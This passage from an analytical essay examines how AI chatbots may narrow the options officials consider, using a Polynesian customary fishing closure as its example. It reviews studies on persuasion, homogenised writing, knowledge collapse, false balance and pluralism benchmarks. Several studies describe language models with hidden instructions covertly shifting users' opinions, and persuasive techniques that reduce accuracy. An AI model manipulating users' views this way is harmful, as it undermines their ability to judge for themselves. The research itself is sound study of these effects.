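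A model can also influence an official who never opens a chatbot, through what other people write with its help. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT to list the best films of all time and then writes the article alone. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, because a person wrote the prose even though the list came from the model. Something similar happens when every writer relies on Google's top results, but AI makes it much easier to flood the web with versions of one answer.

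### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw sentences suggested by GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

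The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Researchers usually class both effects as small.

Convenience explains only part of this. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side. Few people noticed the slant. Of those who disagreed with the assistant, 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with only 10% of those who agreed with it.

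Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers published a larger follow-up in March 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who received biased suggestions from GPT-3.5 ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the suggestions favoured. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so writing alongside the suggestions seems to matter.

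About 30% of the people who were shown suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions were also closer to the view the suggestions favored. This is more striking because people who reject every suggestion are probably more likely than others to have disagreed with that view from the start.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the side the assistant, now GPT-4, had taken, while those of the control group did not. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. The experiments measured only short-term effects.

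### Messages, conversations and search summaries

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) describes research from late 2022 in which 4,829 Americans read either a persuasive message about a policy or a neutral text on a topic such as the history of skiing. Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and support for a ban on assault weapons by 1.8 points. Across four other policies, including a carbon tax, the average increase was 3.2 points. Messages by ordinary people raised support about as much.

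Language models are more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has since compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive.

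The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use facts and evidence, they shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when simply told to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models relied on relevant facts and evidence, some of them wrong. The effects were large in its experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

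These numbers don't apply directly to the village, because in nearly all of these experiments the researchers told the model which side to take, whereas a chatbot that leaves out the rāhui isn't arguing against it. But if facts do the persuading, an answer may persuade without being meant to. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. A long, helpful answer with twenty facts about quotas and none about closures might therefore move a reader towards quotas, although this is an inference from a correlation across persuasive strategies.

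*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested a setting closer than a chat to how people ordinarily look things up. In the experiment, 2,004 people saw mock pages of search results, some with an AI summary that took a position on a public issue. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to its position. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle, but had no greater effect on support for policies.

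Persuasion can also correct mistakes. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with GPT-4.1 a misconception they held about economic policy. The conversations reduced these misconceptions, but by 28% less among people who had been told in a short message that the model was biased against their party.

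That warning had some effect, but the ones about biased autocomplete had none. People may resist more when they hear that a model is hostile to their side, or when they can see that it is trying to change their mind. It is unclear whether a warning about skewed advice on fisheries would work more like that warning or like the autocomplete ones.

### Opinions and ideas

Agreeing with an option is different from thinking of it, for people as well as models. An official could feel the same about quotas as before but no longer think of a closure, and a scale of agreement would not detect the change. To find out whether answers narrow people's ideas, researchers have to look at what people come up with themselves.

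In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested text to 65 of them as they typed. The researchers did not tell the model to favour any culture, so the skew came from the model itself, unlike in most of the persuasion experiments. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food, and always Christmas for a festival.

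With suggestions, the Indian and American essays became more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. To see how far each group had moved towards the other, the team compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who did not. Indians moved towards the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans moved towards the Indians' by 0.12.

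The emails changed most, although they didn't mention food or festivals. A simple program could tell an Indian's email from an American's 82.9% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, and 60% of the time when they had them. Since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, so very little of the difference was left.

The content of the essays changed too. In one essay about Diwali written without AI, the writer worshipped the goddess Laxmi with the family and lit earthen lamps. Another, written with AI suggestions, described lights, sweets, new clothes and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Much of the second essay could have been about Christmas. Describing a rāhui as a "temporary no-take zone" leaves out its cultural meaning in a similar way.

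There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose sushi, while it appeared in three essays by the 36 who had them. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them. Agarwal and colleagues rightly treat these differences as too small to be conclusive. The similarity results are also less certain than they look, because the statistical test treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent even though each essay appeared in dozens of pairs. An essay also records only what someone typed in three minutes, so accepting "lights and sweets" does not mean that a person has forgotten Laxmi.

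A chatbot could give each group more ideas while reducing the number of different ideas across all groups. Suppose each of ten villages holds a meeting about its lagoon, and a chatbot's answer gives every meeting six proposals instead of four. If all ten get the same six, the region has only six proposals, whereas the meetings might have produced fifteen between them without the chatbot. Researchers who counted ideas only within each group would conclude that the chatbot had broadened people's thinking. They would also need to count across groups, and repeat the count a few weeks later without the chatbot to see whether the lost ideas come back.

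### The futures that officials compare

Governments often consider options using scenarios, which are short, consistent accounts of how things might turn out. Planners typically write a handful and ask how each policy would fare in each one. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Improving sustainability science communication* explains that this work connects possible futures to decisions people are making today.

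The choice of scenarios can decide a question before anyone discusses it. Suppose the ministry builds four scenarios for the lagoon, based on whether fish prices rise or fall and whether the sea warms quickly or slowly. Officials can debate quotas, which might do well in two of the scenarios and badly in the others. But the ministry sets the rules in all four, so officials never get to test village control, let alone reject it.

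Laura Pereira, Matthew Ford Gibson and colleagues similarly object that many dominant climate and biodiversity scenarios start from assumptions that leave current systems largely intact, according to the Transformations Community's *New Climate Scenarios for a Just and Liveable Future*. They want scenario work to take justice, other knowledge systems and deep change more seriously, because the stories and models people use affect which futures seem realistic.

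Officials usually have to work within today's institutions, so cautious advice is often good and some scenarios should resemble the present. That doesn't justify making every scenario resemble the present.

Van der Ven's team found a preference for incremental remedies in chatbots' environmental advice, so a model that drafts scenarios could easily add to the problem. There is little evidence on scenarios themselves. Pink, an anthropologist who studies futures, read a discussion among several models, including Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, about how AI could help people understand life in 2050. The discussion was optimistic and presented most difficulties as problems to solve. It included warnings against relying too much on technology, but the proposals that followed were for simulations, games and better data. For conflicts such as the one between oil-dependent communities and climate rules,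 one answer from Grok was to move from "win-lose" to "co-evolution", which Pink thinks gives too little attention to power.

Indigenous knowledge appeared in the discussion mainly as something to add to training data. Pink would prefer Indigenous people to lead the creation of knowledge. This is one expert's reading of one conversation, and a question about how AI can help is bound to get answers about technology. Pink also sees some value in the optimism, since some social scientists now argue for more hope in work on the future.

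Software can also widen the range of scenarios people consider. The Stockholm Resilience Centre describes a project in which researchers used machine learning to sort thousands of scientific papers on governing the high seas into themes. They built scenarios around these themes and wrote them as short science fiction stories. Some of the connections the software found surprised the researchers and gave them new angles for the stories. The software had a narrower job than a chatbot, because it only found patterns in a known set of papers and people interpreted them.

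### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Over many years, small effects on individuals could add up to a loss of knowledge for everyone. Peterson (2024) simulates how this might happen in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. Knowledge collapse here means that the range of information available to people shrinks and that people come to value what lies outside it less. For example, information in an archive is lost in practice if everyone considers the archive too much trouble to visit.

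The simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the two tails.

1. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn something. They can pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI-generated sample, or do nothing.
2. The AI sample comes only from the middle of the curve, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.
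3. Public knowledge is a curve that the program fits to the 100 most recent samples, whatever their source.
4. People earn more when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth. They use past rewards to estimate which kind of sample is worth buying.
5. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and takes public knowledge, as it then stands, for the full range of what there is to know. The limits on the AI samples tighten to match.

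In the fourth step, people can counteract the loss of rare knowledge. As it becomes scarcer, it becomes more valuable to find, and people who notice this will make the effort to look for it. But each person keeps the benefit of what they find, while everyone shares the harm when too many people rely on mainstream knowledge, as when boats overfish a lagoon.

Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth with the Hellinger distance:

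distance = √(½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx)

Here p is the true curve and q is the public one. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. After nine generations, it was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones. When AI samples were 20% cheaper, it was 0.22, which left public knowledge 2.3 times as far from the truth. At a 50% discount, it was 0.40. Peterson gives the multiple in that case as 3.2, but dividing the reported distances gives more than four.

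Much of the narrowing comes from repetition across generations. If everyone took only AI samples from an ordinary bell curve, the samples would have about 42% of the original spread. If the next generation treated that narrower range as the complete bell curve and again used only AI, the spread would fall to about 17%. This example is more extreme than the simulation, where some people continue to draw full samples. Without new generations, public knowledge loses some of its tails and then stops narrowing.

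The size of the collapse also depends on how much the AI leaves out. The default setting removes everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is about 45% of knowledge on an ordinary bell curve. When Peterson moved the cutoff to two standard deviations, which removes only about 5%, the effect was minimal. Faster learning about which samples are useful also reduced the collapse.

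The simulation shows that easier access to common knowledge can make a society know less, under assumptions that may or may not describe real chatbots. Peterson calls the curve a metaphor. The simulation also assumes that AI makes only knowledge from the middle of the curve easier to get, whereas Wright and colleagues found that newer models and retrieval both increased the variety of claims. AI might also make some rare knowledge easier to get, for example by translating an old account in Tahitian for an official who can't read it.

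The model is also hard to apply to the village because it has a single curve for everyone. The rāhui would be in the tail of what the world's officials know, but near the centre of what people on Rapa know. A community could keep its knowledge of a practice intact while ministry officials forgot the practice existed, and a single measure of public knowledge would not distinguish this from the practice dying out.

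### Other ways that knowledge could shrink

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. People who work something out for themselves learn about their own situation and, as a by-product, add a little to what everyone knows. An AI that gives good personal advice removes the reason to make that effort, so people also stop adding to shared knowledge. As the MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises the result, society's stock of useful general knowledge could gradually vanish.

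In this model, the harm comes from AI's accuracy rather than its cultural skew. The MIT Stone Center describes a "sweet spot" in which modestly accurate AI brings a net benefit, while very accurate AI does more harm than good. If the model is right, a chatbot that described the rāhui perfectly could still weaken it by giving young fishers less reason to learn from the people who run it.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes the risk seriously but points out that the result depends on how much people reduce their own effort as AI improves, which the model's creators did not measure. It also questions their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. Newer simulations give people more ways to respond. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes one by Collins and colleagues in which people can copy an AI that tracks the average of what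 people know. Copying takes little effort, but it leaves the population no better off overall, a result known as Rogers' paradox. People escape the paradox if they can override the AI and relearn for themselves when a copied answer fails. In the lagoon, fishers would have to notice that the quota isn't working and have the authority to try something else.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied models rather than people. As AI produces more of the web's text, future models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones, and errors can build up. The researchers asked whether it is better to train one model on everything or several on different parts. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy learned from its share and generated new text, which the researchers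 pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round of training.

They did this for ten rounds and tested how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model was best at first, because it had the most text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models did best on average. The group of 16 started badly and improved. When they used a larger model, 16 did best over the ten rounds instead of four. Mixing 10% of real text into each round helped the single model most, so the advantage of having several became smaller but remained.

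The experiment tested how well tiny models, with 125 to 350 million parameters, predicted text. Despite the title, it did not measure what people know. The copies differed only because they received random portions of the same encyclopedia, which is very different from training one model in Papeete and another in Paris. Still, the experiment gives a reason to want several different models, even if one is better than the rest today.

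### From an answer to a policy

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that a narrower supply of knowledge eventually changes politics through agenda-setting. According to this theory, which dates from 1972 research on the news media, people come to see the subjects they hear about most as the most important, and politicians respond. Chatbots could plausibly have the same effect as newspapers, although officials also hear from unions, scientists, hotel owners and fishers, any of whom can raise an option that chatbots leave out.

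None of these studies traces a model's answer through to a changed policy. The opinion experiments end with a survey, Agarwal's study ends with an essay, and the simulations of collapse don't include governments. Linking their findings requires inference, which could be wrong at any step. People could change their minds a little but vote as before, or officials could think of fewer options but still make the same choice.

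A direct test would have to start before officials draft a policy. Researchers could recruit local councils that are about to write a fishery plan and randomly assign each one an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that must cover customary management, or no chatbot. They would record which options officials first list, which reach the public meeting, and which the council adopts. If the rāhui is missing from the first list only where councils used the ordinary chatbot, and the final plans differ too, the chatbot probably caused the difference. If it is missing from the first list but fishers bring it back at the meeting, the chatbot narrowed what officials considered without changing the policy.

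## When is an uneven answer a fault?

Suppose someone runs that experiment, and the ordinary chatbot keeps the rāhui off the councils' first lists. Its developer might reply that most research on managing fish concerns catch limits, so a good adviser would start there too. A fisher might reply that people in the region actually use closures. Both could be right about the facts, because they are comparing the answer with different baselines.

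### Sixty-six projects out of a hundred

Suppose a model cites 100 restoration projects, 66 of them in rich countries. We can check whether it over-represents those countries by dividing their share of the projects by their share of some baseline. A result of 1 means the two shares match.

If rich countries produce 66% of the published studies on restoration, the ratio is 66/66 = 1, and they are not over-represented. If they hold 22% of the land that governments have pledged to restore, the ratio is 66/22 = 3, and they are over-represented threefold. The model's answers are the same in both cases. The table adds other baselines, again with invented shares.

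| Baseline | Rich countries' share | Over-representation | Why someone might choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published studies | 66% | 1.0 | Readers can check the evidence |
| Projects that specialists recommend | 55% | 1.2 | Specialists judge quality as well as quantity |
| Land pledged for restoration | 22% | 3.0 | Advice should cover the places where the work will happen |
| Population | 15% | 4.4 | Every person counts equally |
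| People living on damaged land | 11% | 6.0 | They know the place and bear the consequences |

Counting how many people hold each view suits questions about what people want, but it can't show whether a planting method works. When a plan will change people's lives, the views of those affected are a better standard, though researchers have to ask them directly. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) warns that policymakers who rely on a model's picture of marginalised communities may design climate solutions without those communities' real input.

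Specialists know things that published texts leave out. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) describe models' answers to a question about detecting a gravitational waveform. Some answers included bizarre suggestions that anyone who had worked on the experiment would have ruled out, since nobody can turn a large detector to face another way. But someone has to choose which specialists to consult, and that choice can be skewed too.

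With this many defensible baselines, a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. Even a carefully built baseline affects the result. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They compared the answers with 243 arguments written by a professional debater, in nearly equal numbers for and against. On the economic questions, every model included more left-wing arguments than right-wing ones. But the list itself had slightly more left-wing arguments, 41 against 36, for a score of +0.063. Grok 4 scored about +0.015, so it leaned slightly left if the baseline is zero and slightly right if the baseline is the list.

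Counting arguments also misses how an answer treats them. On social questions, 62.5% of answers opened with a libertarian argument. Answers that opened with an authoritarian argument did so only to dismiss it 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for libertarian openings. An answer can therefore include both sides and still favour one. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan point out that none of this shows which arguments are correct. Under their list, roughly equal emphasis counts as neutral, which is reasonable for capital punishment but would be a poor standard for whether human activity is warming the climate.

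### Equal space for unequal evidence

Suppose the village asks whether hotter water bleaches coral, and half of the answer explains why some people doubt it. The answer looks fair but misleads the village about what researchers know. This is false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. It often begins with a journalist's good intention to let readers decide. That works for opinions, but not for checkable facts, which don't lie halfway between competing claims.

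Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models slide into false balance when a user doubts the science. Three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, answered questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. The user's tone ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. (The paper counts 135,000 responses, although its own breakdown of three models, three subjects and 22,500 conditions multiplies to 202,500.)

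None of the models gave sceptical users falsely balanced answers. Software measured how often answers used phrases that assert the scientific consensus, hedge, or present two equal sides. Llama's climate answers used consensus phrases nearly three times as often with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones, while hedging and two-sided phrases stayed flat. Qwen's consensus phrases increased by less than half as much, and Mistral's hardly changed. A judge who compared Llama's answers in pairs found the reply to the sceptic firmer 63.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

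The pattern did not hold everywhere. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. Its statements of fact about climate also weakened over five turns of increasing pressure, although its rebuttals of climate myths became firmer. The longer conversations covered few questions, and all three models are far smaller than those behind the best-known chatbots. Phrase counts can also miss an answer that includes three paragraphs on a fringe view in a calm tone. However, a judge who scored whole answers in the single-turn tests also found almost no false balance.

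Larger chatbots have done worse on harder questions. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a February 2025 test of five chatbots, with 250 questions on subjects such as vaccines, stem cells and nutrition. Raters looked for false balance among other faults, and judged half of the answers problematic. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 worst answers. The researchers wrote the questions to tempt chatbots into giving bad advice, and their overall figures do not separate false balance from plain error.

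A developer can also cause false balance by trying to make a model neutral. According to *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views*, The Daily Climate's summary of an E&E News report, developers adjusted Grok to seem politically neutral, and it then presented discredited climate views alongside mainstream science. Such answers may not be typical, since the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025), in *Consensus machines*, found Grok mostly accurate on climate, vaccines and evolution. Still, requiring balance on every question would make answers on settled questions worse.

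### What the published record leaves out

A defender of uneven answers can argue that a model should give more space to whatever has more evidence. The usual reply is that the amount of evidence also depends on who had money for research, access to journals and good English.

In an invented example, rich and poor countries each have 30 ways of managing a fishery, and half of each group's methods work. Funded researchers study 20 of the rich countries' methods but only 2 of the poor countries'. Journals then report ten successes from rich countries and one from poor ones. A model that counts successes will credit rich countries with ten times as much knowledge, although the success rate is 50% in both groups.

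Language adds to the gap. In the introduction to *Against Decolonisation* (2022), the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò recalls children in Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana who went to school in one language and lived the rest of their lives in another. He writes that many African scholars came to assume their own languages were good only for everyday talk. According to BMJ Group, the scientific text that chatbots draw on is also typically limited to open-access or publicly available articles, which make up only 30–50% of published studies.

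So "there is little evidence for closures" could mean that researchers tested closures and they failed, or that hardly anyone tested them. A good answer to the village would make clear which is true. It would also account for where the evidence comes from, because fifty studies of quotas in the North Atlantic may reveal little about a Polynesian lagoon.

This reply explains why a practice might lack studies, but it gives no reason to think that the practice works. Many untested ideas are wrong, including those from rich countries.

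### Philosophers on plural knowledge

Philosophers have long argued about whose knowledge counts. Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) argues that evidence supports a theory only with the help of background assumptions. For example, archaeologists who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took chipped stones for hunting tools, while those who started from women's gathering thought they were for preparing plants. People rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares, so science needs critics who don't share them. Sandra Harding also held that all knowledge is socially situated, and for much the same reason she argued that research should start from the lives of marginalised people.

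Longino argues that critics need places to publish and a fair hearing, but they also need standards in common with the people they criticise. The community, in turn, has to change its views when criticism succeeds. A model that mentions a successful criticism but leaves its advice unchanged does not meet this last requirement.

Boaventura de Sousa Santos, a Portuguese sociologist, makes a more political argument in *Epistemologies of the South* (2014). He holds that colonial rule destroyed ways of knowing along with the communities that maintained them, and calls this "epistemicide". His remedy is an "ecology of knowledges", in which people judge science and other traditions by what each can do in a particular situation. One of his examples is Bali, where temple priests had long coordinated the irrigation of rice terraces. Green Revolution planners dismissed the system as superstition and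 replaced it. Harvests suffered, and farmers eventually returned to the priests' schedule.

The Bali case is persuasive because everyone involved could agree on what a bad harvest was. Santos needs a shared measure like this to show that the planners were wrong, so the example is less radical than it first appears.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian's *Epistemic Relativism* defines relativism about knowledge as the family of views on which evidence justifies a belief only relative to something else, typically a system of standards. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), he defends shared standards against the idea that there are many "equally valid" ways of knowing the world. He also thinks this idea is a poor defence for the oppressed. If each group has its own standards, neither the village nor a ministry can tell the other that it is wrong about the lagoon.

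In *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, MacFarlane examines the main example in Boghossian's book, the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over whether the Earth moves. Galileo relied on his telescope, and Bellarmine gave great weight to the Bible. Neither man could defend his basic standards without using them, so a relativist concludes that each was right by his own standards. Boghossian answers that Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible, expected it to contain the same words the next day, and used logic to draw conclusions from it. Boghossian concludes that the two men shared the same basic standards and disagreed only about whether the Bible was good evidence.

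MacFarlane thinks this is too hasty. Standards such as "trust what you see" can be outweighed, and what outweighs them depends on what a person already believes. Bellarmine could consistently treat revelation as one more basic standard and balance it against the others. On this view, two people can see the same evidence and reasonably reach different conclusions.

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs, makes the disagreement precise:

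new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose a fisher thinks there is a 50% chance that closures restore fish, and an official thinks the chance is 5%. Both then see a good season, which is four times as likely if closures work as if they don't. The fisher's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, and the official's go from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%. Both have reasoned correctly, and they still disagree. After four such seasons, if each counts as separate evidence, the fisher is at 99.6% and the official at 93%. Different starting points can therefore justify disagreement for a while, but much less once good evidence has accumulated.

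Philosophers still disagree about this. In June 2026, a report on the humanities by Boghossian, Anthony Appiah and others called the case against relativism about knowledge "overwhelming". Boghossian explained that by relativism they meant only the narrow view that standards of knowledge always depend on moral or practical values. Leiter (2026), in *Apparently Anthony Appiah has not read Carnap*, objected that philosophers such as Jason Stanley defend that view and that nobody has refuted them.

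### What "Western" and "Indigenous" hide

Táíwò criticises people who want to "decolonise" knowledge. He accepts the original meaning of decolonisation, in which a colony becomes self-governing. But he rejects the newer demand that former colonies give up every idea or institution with a trace of the colonial past, because it ignores what colonised people chose to do with those ideas. Julius Nyerere, for example, condemned colonialism but admired John Stuart Mill and translated Shakespeare into Swahili. Táíwò argues that even when a practice did begin under colonial rule, its origin is not enough to condemn it.

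This doesn't excuse chatbots that leave Walter Rodney out of an answer about development. Táíwò wants more attention to African thinkers, provided readers argue with them as they would with anyone else. He criticizes "equivalence-ism", in which scholars present whatever they find in Indigenous life as philosophy without examining it. A model that praised every custom would have the same fault.

Táíwò's book also shows how much a label like "African" can hide. He notes that "the West" is an idea while "Africa" is a place, so the two are poor opposites. Léopold Sédar Senghor, the poet who became Senegal's first president, hoped Africans could bring some good out of the evil of colonisation, and regretted that they had not been free to choose what to take from Europe. Tsenay Serequeberhan treats Senghor as a product of colonial schooling. John Ayotunde Isola Bewaji thinks Yorùbá culture has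 nothing to learn from Western modernity, while Kwasi Wiredu wanted people to examine every idea critically, whether inherited or borrowed. An answer that adds a single "African view" has to leave out what most of these thinkers believe.

The label "Western" is no better, since it covers philosophers who disagree, such as Boghossian and Richard Rorty, the American whose defence of Bellarmine Boghossian was answering. The label "Indigenous" can hide differences of power. People who fished to eat may have viewed the rāhui differently from the Tahitian nobles who imposed it. By Táíwò's reasoning, the modern rāhui is just as Polynesian even though it relies on government regulations.

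Labels help researchers find gaps. Urzedo's team needed a category for Indigenous and community groups to discover how rarely ChatGPT named them. The label becomes a problem when a developer fills the gap with a sentence that begins "Indigenous peoples believe", because it attributes one view to many different peoples.

### When is variety wanted?

Some questions need one answer and others need several. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) sorts requests into eight types. The table shows six of them.

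| Type of request | Example | Variety wanted between answers |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Different methods, same result |
| Problem with many partly checkable solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Different strategies |
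| Information about history or society | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Different factual perspectives |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Different views |

They warn that a model pushed to vary its answers on history might misstate what happened. In a small study, they asked 22 people whether pairs of answers differed in a meaningful way. Half saw the definition for each type of request and half did not, and the majority verdicts of the two halves agreed closely. This supports the table's account of what counts as a difference, but the researchers did not ask whether participants wanted the answers to differ.

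The village's question looks most like the room, but it contains smaller questions of different types.

Whether a closure increases the number of fish is a factual question whose answer doesn't depend on who is counting, so Boghossian's argument is strongest here. Variety helps only where the evidence is divided, and the answer should then explain the division. Longino's argument still applies to how researchers count and which fish they leave out. Much local knowledge also doesn't compete with science. An older fisher who has watched a species spawn in the same month for forty years is using observation and induction, two of the standards Boghossian defends.

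Santos has the better case on the practical question of what the village should do. A method that works elsewhere can fail in this lagoon, and the people who fish there may know why. A good answer would compare several strategies and judge each by the results the village cares about. An answer that covers only quotas is at fault if closures have comparable support, even if everything it says about quotas is true.

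Who should control the lagoon is partly a question of values. Evidence can show how each arrangement would affect catches and incomes, but it can't determine how much a community's authority is worth. Population or the people affected are better baselines here than published studies. *EcoEval*, a 2025 test of models on climate, similarly asks for correct information on the science and balanced guidance on policy. Táíwò's warning also applies. Some villagers may prefer quotas, so an adviser shouldn't assume that a rāhui is their authentic choice.

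These demands can conflict within one answer. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. Factual accuracy and safety require every answer to agree on drug interactions and dangerous doses, while usefulness requires a range of treatments. Fair representation also calls for variety and can conflict with accuracy. For example, leaving a patient's age and race out of a medical answer may avoid a stereotype but make the diagnosis worse. The paper identifies such conflicts but gives no rule for resolving them.

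Each answer also needs variety of its own, even if the answers vary as a group. If half of the villages that ask hear only about quotas and the other half only about rāhui, the pooled answers will look varied, but no village will have heard both options.

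## What makes answers more plural, and at what cost?

The village can reword its question in a minute, but training a model on Polynesian fishing records would take far longer and require the consent of the people who hold that knowledge.

Naming the country or community in the question is the easiest remedy. It often helps with survey answers but sometimes produces caricatures. Supplying documents also widens the range of claims, although in the CulturalNB tests models often still centred their English answers on the globally dominant account. A user can also ask for several perspectives. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and found that prompting changed the perspectives they gave much more in some models than in others.

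### Seven traditions in one answer

Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026), in *WorldView-Bench*, asked eight models 175 open questions, such as whether wealthy nations have a moral obligation to aid poorer ones. GPT-4o then picked out the cultural references in each answer. It sorted them into seven traditions (Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African and Indigenous) and an eighth class called "Others". The score measures how evenly the references are spread:

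score = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 8

Here pᵢ is the share of references in class i. The numerator is the same Shannon entropy that Wright and colleagues used to count claims. Dividing it by ln 8, its maximum for eight classes, gives a score from 0 to 100%. If every reference is Western, the score is 0. A split of 92% and 8% between two classes gives 13%, and an even split between two gives 33%.

With no special instructions, the eight models averaged 13%. Instructing them to draw on many traditions and ways of knowing doubled the average to 26%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 56%. The researchers then set up a group of agents by giving copies of GPT-4o different instructions. Each agent answered from one tradition, and another copy merged the answers. The group scored 94%.

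The rise from 13% to 94% exaggerates what the agents added, because 13% is an average over eight models and 94% comes from GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o already had the third-best score without the agents.

The agents' instructions also account for much of the result. The Islamic agent, for instance, is instructed to cite the Quran, the Hadith and scholars such as Al-Ghazali in ethical and historical discussions. If the agents only followed their instructions, with each of the seven traditions supplying a seventh of the references and "Others" supplying none, the score would be ln 7 / ln 8, or 94%, which matches the published figure.

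The score measures labels much more directly than understanding. A sentence about "the Indigenous respect for nature" counts as a reference, just as an explanation of who may close a lagoon does. GPT-4o also both wrote and judged the group's answers, and the method doesn't have people from a tradition check what an answer attributes to them. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model could answer a question about work and personal life with health research and mention no culture, and those references would go under "Others".

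*Advancing Equitable AI* (2025) gives another reason to distrust labels, because people who live in a culture have little need to keep naming it. In answers to 54 questions about Latin America, ChatGPT used regional keywords nearly five times as often as one set of Latin American users and about 14 times as often as another.

### A debate between five invented people

In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (January 2026), Tan, Jiang and colleagues had agents respond to one another before a summary was written. They gave each agent a fictional persona. One is a 29-year-old urban planner in Amsterdam, another runs a small catering business in Amman, and the others live in Guangzhou, Nairobi and Chennai.

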